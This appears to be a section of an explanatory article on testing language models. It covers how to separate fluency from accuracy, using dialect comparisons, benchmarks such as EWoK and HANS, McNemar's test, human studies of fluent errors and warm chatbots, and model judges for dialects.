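All three models lose 8 points in the dialect. Model A's loss seems to come from the dialect itself. Model B loses nearly as much from any rewording, and Model C loses nearly as much from any text that is hard to predict. Neither control would reveal a damaged dialect question, so speakers of the dialect still have to check the questions.

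### Same form, different meaning

A tester can also compare sentences that are all grammatical but fit different situations, so that a model can't choose the correct one by grammar alone. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,374 items of this kind about physical, spatial and social matters. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The model must match each turn with the correct sentence, "The piano is right of Ali" or "The piano is left of Ali".

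The score compares the probability of the same sentence after each turn. Here is an invented example.

| Sentence | Probability after "Ali turns left" | Probability after "Ali turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| "The piano is right of Ali" | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| "The piano is left of Ali" | 0.008 | 0.010 |

This model gives "right of Ali" a higher probability whichever way Ali turns, perhaps because "right" is a more common word. But each sentence is more probable after the turn that makes it true, so the model gets the full point. A model that gets only one of the two sentences right gets half a point, and guessing scores 50% on average. The "let alone" test removes general preferences in a similar way.

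The best of the 20 open models, Falcon 40B Instruct, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. The models averaged 86% on items about social interactions but only 62% on items about spatial relations, such as the one about Ali's piano. People scored 96% on the spatial items. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The score may not measure meaning alone, because "dropped" and "toward the ground" often occur together in text, and a model could match them without working out what happened. Ivanova and colleagues checked this with a simple program that compares the words in two sentences and ignores their order. Models tended to do better where this program did better, while people's scores did not depend on it. But the program scored only 39%, so word association alone is unlikely to explain a score of 80%.

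Other details that shouldn't matter also affected the scores. Models did worse on longer items, and swapping the names, objects and places changed some models' scores by up to 7 points. A 3-point difference between two models on a test like this may therefore mean very little.

The answer key needs checking too. In one item, a bakery is north of Chao, he turns around, and the bakery is now south of him. Many people rated this as plausible, although turning around doesn't change which way is north. On other items, people had reason to disagree with the key. In one, the answer marked plausible was that Chao might not see a cooler inside a car, but a cooler is large and cars have windows.

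### Form and meaning in conflict

A harder test for a model uses examples whose wording suggests a different answer than their meaning requires. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known early example, HANS, for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it, so a model that relies on shared words will wrongly predict that it does.

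HANS has 30,000 items. In half of them, the shortcut gives the right answer, as in "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer". The four models tested, including Google's BERT, were nearly perfect on that half. On the other half, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. The models were following the shortcut very consistently, but a tester who looked only at the average of the two halves, which was near 50%, would have concluded that they were guessing.

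Such a low score doesn't show that a model knows no grammar or meaning. BERT did well on separate tests of whether verbs agree with their subjects, which require it to tell a subject from an object. But its training data for this task contained 2,158 examples that supported the shared-words shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so the shortcut usually gave the right answer. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models improved. The test is therefore good evidence that those models relied on surface patterns, but not that language models learn only surface patterns.

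Shaib and colleagues tested whether models respond to a sentence's grammatical pattern rather than its meaning. They define a template as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but makes no sense, yet a model they tested still answered "France".

To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples of facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template. They then changed the words or used a template from a different kind of fact. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer.

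| Wording | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 75% | 63% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, which suggests that the sentence's meaning had little effect on the model's answer. But when the words were replaced with random ones, the model usually failed to give the expected answer. These models therefore needed more than the right sequence of parts of speech, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of them.

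Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell by about 40 points when the researchers used a template from another subject. A model that had simply memorised that Paris goes with France could also answer "France" to a nonsensical question, but it should do so in any template.

However, the training data made reliance on templates almost inevitable. The sentences were worded to avoid giving away the subject and stated only that two things were associated, so the template was one of the few clues to the kind of answer required. The experiment shows that models can learn to associate a template with a subject, but not how much they do so in ordinary training.

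Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, but that evidence is much weaker. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as belonging to another subject if it answered incorrectly. This sorting would be expected to produce lower scores in the second group even if the model had never linked templates with subjects. The samples also seem to have been small, since Llama 4 Maverick's scores for familiar templates on one task were all multiples of one sixth.

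Many of the items also have no right answer. "Where is Paris undefined?" is nonsense, and a person might well reply "France", assuming the question contained a mistake. HANS is better designed in this respect because every item has a definite answer. In half of the items, that answer differs from the one the shortcut gives.

### Writing a language and judging it

All of these designs test whether a model gets the content right. Fluent writing doesn't establish that a model has mastered the form, because it can write well and still accept ungrammatical sentences.

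*M-GATE* tests whether a model can detect if a sentence contains a grammatical error. Linguists wrote 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error. For example, the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand") has the wrong ending on the country's name, which should be "Thaimaahan".

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer. The best of the 53 models scored only 0.36, which is what a model would get if it classified 34 of the 50 faulty sentences and 34 of the 50 correct ones accurately, or 68% overall. Most models scored close to zero, including some that translated competently, and they accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones.

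The linguists kept a sentence only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and the final test used the hardest of those. A model could therefore judge nearly every ordinary sentence correctly and still score close to zero, so the results don't show that these models miss nearly half of all grammatical errors. The five models used to choose the sentences were at a particular disadvantage, though the choice made little difference to the scores of the strongest Google and OpenAI models.

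The comparison with translation is also indirect. Models translated English sentences into another language and back, and graders compared only the two English versions, so a clumsy Finnish or Czech translation could get full marks if it preserved the meaning. The results show that models can preserve meaning in a language without reliably spotting errors in it, but they don't measure how fluently the models wrote.

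A model's probabilities may also reflect more grammatical knowledge than its answers to direct questions do. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested this with 1,444 minimal pairs. They compared the probabilities that 19 models gave to the two sentences in each pair, then labelled the sentences A and B and asked which was correct, once in each order.

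Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs, because they nearly always chose the same letter regardless of which sentence it stood for. Asking only once would have revealed which letter each model preferred but almost nothing about its grammar.

One of the less consistent models, the base version of Gemma 3 12B, chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet its score for prompted answers was 84.6%. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this to its preference for a letter. But the score averages the model's preferences over both orders, which should cancel out a steady letter bias. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 nats and the correct sentence by 0.5. Its preference for the correct sentence is then 3.5 when that sentence is A and −2.5 when it is B. It answers "A" both times, but the average is 0.5 in favour of the correct sentence.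 Gemma's high score may therefore reflect knowledge of grammar that its answers don't show.

Comparing probabilities can also mislead when one sentence has more tokens than the other. Ukrainian has a special form for addressing people by name, so standard usage requires "Olezhe, come in" and not "Oleh, come in". On average, the models gave the correct form the higher probability in only 15% of these pairs, compared with 95% for verb agreement. But the special form often takes more tokens, which tends to lower a sentence's total probability. Averaging over tokens raised the score of Lapa 12B, a model adapted to Ukrainian, from 56% to 95%.

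The correct answers also come from published rules that not everybody follows. On borrowed expressions, the models did worst where people commonly use the version that the handbooks reject. A model that prefers that version may score badly but sound natural to a Ukrainian speaker.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions in the standard variety and the same 1,000 in a dialect. The numbers are invented.

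| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in standard | 690 | 110 | 800 |
| Wrong in standard | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% in the standard variety and 72% in the dialect. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the 140 questions answered correctly in one variety but not the other. If the variety made no difference, about 70 of these would be correct only in the standard and 70 only in the dialect, but the actual split is 110 to 30.

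Let b be the number right only in the standard and c the number right only in the dialect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the statistic as:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 30)² / (110 + 30) = 6,400 / 140 ≈ 45.7

If the variety made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 45.7 is very strong evidence of a real difference. Babarytskyi and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it and gives about 44.6.

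With few questions, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does by treating each disagreement like a coin toss. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), only one method solves 8 of 20 problems, and only the other solves 1. The difference in accuracy is 35 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time by chance.

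McNemar's statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap. In the invented example, the fall is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.7 to 10.3 points. The calculation assumes the questions are independent. If the tester had made 1,000 questions by changing the names in 50 templates, the uncertainty would probably be larger.

The same two accuracy scores could come from a model whose answers changed much more often. Suppose it answered 210 questions correctly only in the standard variety and 130 only in the dialect. Accuracy would still fall from 80% to 72%, but switching varieties would have changed whether the model was right on 340 questions instead of 140. That would suggest the model relies more on surface form, unless its answers also changed that often when it was given the same question twice.

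To find out whether fluency falls too, the tester needs speakers of the relevant language variety to rate how fluent the answers are without knowing which are correct. The ratings could show any of four patterns.

| Accuracy in dialect | Fluency of the answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The dialect makes the content worse, but the writing doesn't show it |
| Falls | Falls | The model is weaker in the dialect generally, or trouble with form is causing the errors |
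| Holds | Falls | The model understands the questions but writes its answers poorly |
| Holds | Holds | These questions reveal no gap |

Suppose the average fluency rating is 4.5 out of 5 for answers to the standard questions and 4.4 for answers to the dialect ones. The tester can say that fluency holds only if they decided beforehand how large a fall would matter. If they chose 0.3 points, and the confidence interval for the fall runs from 0 to 0.2, the result fits the first row of the table. The lack of a statistically significant difference would not be enough to show that fluency holds, because a small study can easily miss a real fall.

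An average can also hide a change in the answers that matter most. If the 110 answers that became wrong in the dialect averaged 4.0 and the rest stayed at 4.5, the overall average would fall by only about 0.06. The tester should therefore check those 110 separately. If they are as fluent as the correct answers, a reader can't spot the errors from the quality of the writing.

If the model replies in standard English to both versions, its answers will almost certainly stay fluent, but the ratings won't measure how well it writes the dialect.

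### A procedure for testers

A tester could use the following steps to separate fluency from accuracy and find out which claim about surface learning the results support.

1. Write each question in the standard variety and the dialect, and have speakers of the dialect answer both versions. Remove any pair where the change of wording changes their answers. This step doesn't support any of the three claims, but without it a fall in accuracy may only mean that some questions are damaged.

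2. Give the model each original question twice, followed by a standard paraphrase, a noisy version and the dialect version, each in a fresh conversation. If there are answer options, present them in more than one order. Surface reliance is the likely explanation if the model's answers change more when the wording changes than when the same question is repeated. If accuracy falls further in the dialect than with either control, the dialect itself is probably part of the cause.

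3. Have speakers rate the fluency of the answers, and compare the correct answers with the incorrect ones. The ratings show whether fluency and accuracy come apart, but can't show which of the three claims is true.

4. Test the model on minimal pairs in the dialect, using probabilities where the developer makes them available and questions in both orders where it doesn't. If the model does badly, the fall in accuracy may come from a gap in its knowledge of form. It would then be a poor example of a model that has mastered form but not meaning.

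5. Test meaning with items like those in EWoK, and check whether a simple program that ignores word order can solve them. If the model does well on items the program can't solve, this is evidence against the surface-only claim. If it does badly, the claim remains possible, but the items may just be hard.

6. Add items like those in HANS, where the wording suggests one answer and the meaning requires another. A model that scores near 100% when the two agree and near zero when they conflict is relying on the wording. This is strong evidence of surface reliance, but the model may still represent the meaning without using it.

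7. To test the surface-first claim, repeat the tests of form and meaning on checkpoints from the model's training, using grammatical rules and facts matched for frequency and difficulty. If the model still learns the rules first, that supports the claim.

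## Do readers and automatic graders mistake fluency for accuracy?

Many tests rely on people, or on another language model, to judge whether an answer is correct. If fluent writing makes a wrong answer look right, these judges will miss some errors. For example, crowd workers gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, although the training had not made those models more accurate.

Suppose raters give each answer a single score out of 5 that averages its accuracy and fluency. An answer that is right but clumsy, and deserves 5 for accuracy and 2 for fluency, gets 3.5. So does an answer that is fluent but mostly wrong, and deserves 2 for accuracy and 5 for fluency.

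Asking raters for separate fluency and accuracy scores helps only if they can judge one without being influenced by the other. Suppose each point of fluency above 3 raises the accuracy score by half a point, and each point below 3 lowers it by half a point. The clumsy answer then gets 4.5 for accuracy and the fluent one gets 3, so the accuracy gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5.

### Can people spot errors in a fluent answer?

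Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one accurate, one with a small error and one with a large error. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the accurate answer was white. The answer with the small error was "a pale violet hue", and the one with the large error was neon green, with the added claim that the colour was a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

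The 419 participants, all in the United States, each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small error | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large error | 2.56 | 2.30 |

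On average, people could tell the three kinds of answer apart, but they often missed individual errors. Without a warning, they recognised 25.3% of the answers with small errors and 48.4% of those with large ones. The warning raised these figures to 31.8% and 57.4%, and did not make people significantly more suspicious of accurate answers.

The paper says that participants who received no warning detected errors at or below chance, but that depends on how the researchers converted ratings into right and wrong judgments. If a rating of 1 or 2 counted as recognising an error, somebody clicking at random would recognise 40% of them, and the result for large errors would be slightly above chance. A participant who chose 3 because they weren't sure would also count as missing the error, so missing an error would not necessarily mean believing it.

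ChatGPT wrote all the answers, so they were presumably all fluent, and we can't tell from the study whether fluency made people miss the errors. Someone who doesn't know what colour the sun looks from space could also miss the mistake in a badly written answer. The tone also changed along with the content, and the talk of secrets may have helped people spot some of the large errors.

Participants could also click buttons to like, dislike or share an answer. They liked 71% of the accurate answers, 52% of those with small errors and 34% of those with large errors. The warning lowered the accuracy ratings of false answers but had no significant effect on likes. A developer who treats likes as a sign of correctness would therefore reward many false answers.

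### Does a friendly style make errors more convincing?

A stricter experiment would change the style and keep the facts the same. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did this by varying how warm a chatbot sounded. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which had already answered three of them correctly and three incorrectly. For example, it might name Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

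Half the answers came from a neutral chatbot. The other half came from a warm chatbot, which rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one style. Participants could use other sources, and the page had a button that opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

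People agreed with the warm chatbot's errors more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training models to be warm makes them less accurate, so warmth may both add errors and make people more likely to accept them.

The effect might be larger in ordinary use, for two reasons. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That removed people who weren't trying, but probably also some who trusted the chatbot most.

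A second experiment found a similar effect with health advice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a conversational chatbot more than an impersonal one, even when its information was badly wrong. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, the 477 participants saw false claims, including that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The conversational version made small talk, remembered details about the user and typed out its replies gradually, while the other replied instantly and impersonally.

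Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to conversation, which they say weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human judgment. But the two versions of the chatbot differed in several ways at once, so the effect could come from its memory or typing speed as much as from its language.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a chatbot's politeness made them less susceptible to its false answers. A pleasant manner therefore doesn't always make people less careful. Warmth, small talk and politeness may have different effects, and none of them is the same as fluency, since a curt answer can also be fluent.

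### Who checks the answers?

Checking an answer against another source should limit the influence of style, but many people don't check. In Yazan and colleagues' study, whether participants checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. Some checked whatever the chatbot wrote, and others accepted its answers by default.

If one group of raters grades a model's answers in the standard language and another grades its answers in dialect, a difference in the raters' checking habits could look like a difference in the model's accuracy. Having every rater grade some of each would avoid this.

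Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't always help, either. People who consulted other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, tended to be more accurate, but visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions on which search results conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results. People also chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

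In Liao and Sundar's experiment, merely offering people a button to verify the information made almost no difference. Digital Trends reports that people who used the button trusted the chatbot less and found the information less credible, but half of those offered it did not use it.

### Can a language model grade dialect answers?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model to grade answers. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) compared model grades with native speakers' grades in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), three dialects of England (Yorkshire, Cornish, and Geordie, from around Newcastle) and West Frisian, a language of the Netherlands closely related to English.

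Three native speakers graded each answer on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was in the right variety, whether it made sense and was culturally accurate, whether it was grammatical, and whether it followed the instructions. An answer passed only if it met all six. Five models then tried to predict whether each answer had passed, and the table gives their average accuracy. The pass rate is a range because it varied with the model that wrote the answers.

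| Variety | Agreement between people | Answers that passed | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 0.98 | 80% to 96% | 83.7% |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 94% to 98% | 79.6% |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 53% to 71% | 59.7% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 7% to 39% | 76.6% |
| Cornish | 0.51 | 19% to 58% | 55.5% |

Li and de Wynter conclude that model judges match people well only on dialects where people agree with one another. Among the four English dialects, the judges did much better on the two where agreement between people was high. West Frisian doesn't fit the pattern, since people agreed slightly less on it than on Geordie, but the models predicted people's grades much better on West Frisian.

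Another, simpler explanation for the high scores is that nearly all the Yorkshire answers passed. A judge that passed every answer would have been right at least 94% of the time, while the best of the five models, GPT-4.1, was right 91.0%. Its score therefore doesn't show that it could tell good Yorkshire answers from bad ones.

The measure of human agreement has a similar weakness. It is called AC1, and for two raters it is:

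AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters pass. Suppose two raters grade 100 answers. Both pass 90 of them, and each passes 5 that the other fails. They agree 90% of the time and q is 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. That counts as near-perfect agreement, although the raters never failed the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, estimates chance agreement differently and is about −0.05 here.

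Li and de Wynter chose AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers get the same grade. But when there are hardly any bad answers to grade, AC1 can't show whether raters would agree about them. Researchers could test whether human agreement limits model judges by giving them equal numbers of good and bad answers in every dialect.

The grades also combine form and content, so an answer would fail if it was in standard English instead of AAVE or if its content was wrong. It's therefore impossible to tell from the overall scores whether fluent writing made the judges overlook errors. The reward models that Yang tested, another kind of automatic grader, had no consistent bias towards standard English.

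### What can testers do about it?

One remedy is to have different people rate style and content, so that no rater's opinion of the style can carry over directly into a rating of the content. The content raters would still see the style, so this would not remove its influence completely.

Li and de Wynter tried something similar with model judges. They asked the judges about one criterion at a time, then combined the results. This was 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, at predicting the overall grades than asking for a single grade. But combining six judgments combines their errors. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully acceptable answer only 0.95^6, or 74%, of the time. The result is a reason not to combine the separate scores this way, but it doesn't show that the separate scores are less useful. The experiment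 also didn't test whether separating the criteria reduces the influence of style, for models or for people.

Native speakers are the best judges of fluency, because they notice problems that others can miss. In Li and de Wynter's study, Cornish raters often complained that models asked for Cornish English had used words from Cornish, a separate Celtic language. Al Kautsar and colleagues found that GPT-5 and human raters disagreed far more about the fluency of Emirati translations than about their meaning. But the Cornish raters agreed only moderately with each other, so testers need several native speakers and should report how often they agreed.

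Testers can also train a model judge on native speakers' grades. After this training, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 55.2% to 70.0% on Cornish answers and from 84.2% to 96.0% on Yorkshire ones. The Cornish gain looks real, though the test had only 203 answers. The Yorkshire gain may only mean that the model learned to pass nearly every answer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of good answers it passed, was 98.0%. If 96% of the answers were good, a judge that passed every answer would also have an accuracy of 96% and an F1 score of 98.0% (2 × 0.96 / (1 + 0.96)).

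An answer key is the safest way to grade accuracy. If a question has one correct option or number, the grader can ignore how well the model explained its answer. Longer answers need a list of required points, which experts should write before they see any answers, as the Saudi experts did. Raters still have to decide whether an answer makes each point, so style could have some influence, but they no longer have to judge accuracy from a general impression.

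Raters who have no answer key need sources. The experiments on checking suggest that a search button isn't enough, because many people won't use it and search results can mislead those who do. A tester could instead give every rater the same reliable passage and ask them to mark the sentence that supports or contradicts each claim. A general warning is easy to add and helped Nahar and colleagues' participants, but those who were warned still missed more than two-thirds of the small errors.

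To blind raters to style, a tester could have every answer rewritten in the same plain wording, or reduced to a list of claims, before raters judge the content. Yazan and colleagues' result gives this some indirect support, since people accepted fewer wrong answers in the neutral style. But they compared two styles and did not test whether rewriting improves ratings. Rewriting can also change the content, as it did with some dialect questions, and a model doing the rewriting may correct an error unnoticed, so somebody would have to compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

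A tester can also measure how much style affects a particular group of raters. The tester takes answers already known to be right or wrong, half of each, and prepares a fluent and a clumsy version of every answer with the same content. Each rater sees only one version of an answer. If the wrong answers get an average accuracy rating of 3.0 when fluent and 2.2 when clumsy, fluency has added 0.8 points, and a difference of that size between two models' ratings could be due entirely to style.
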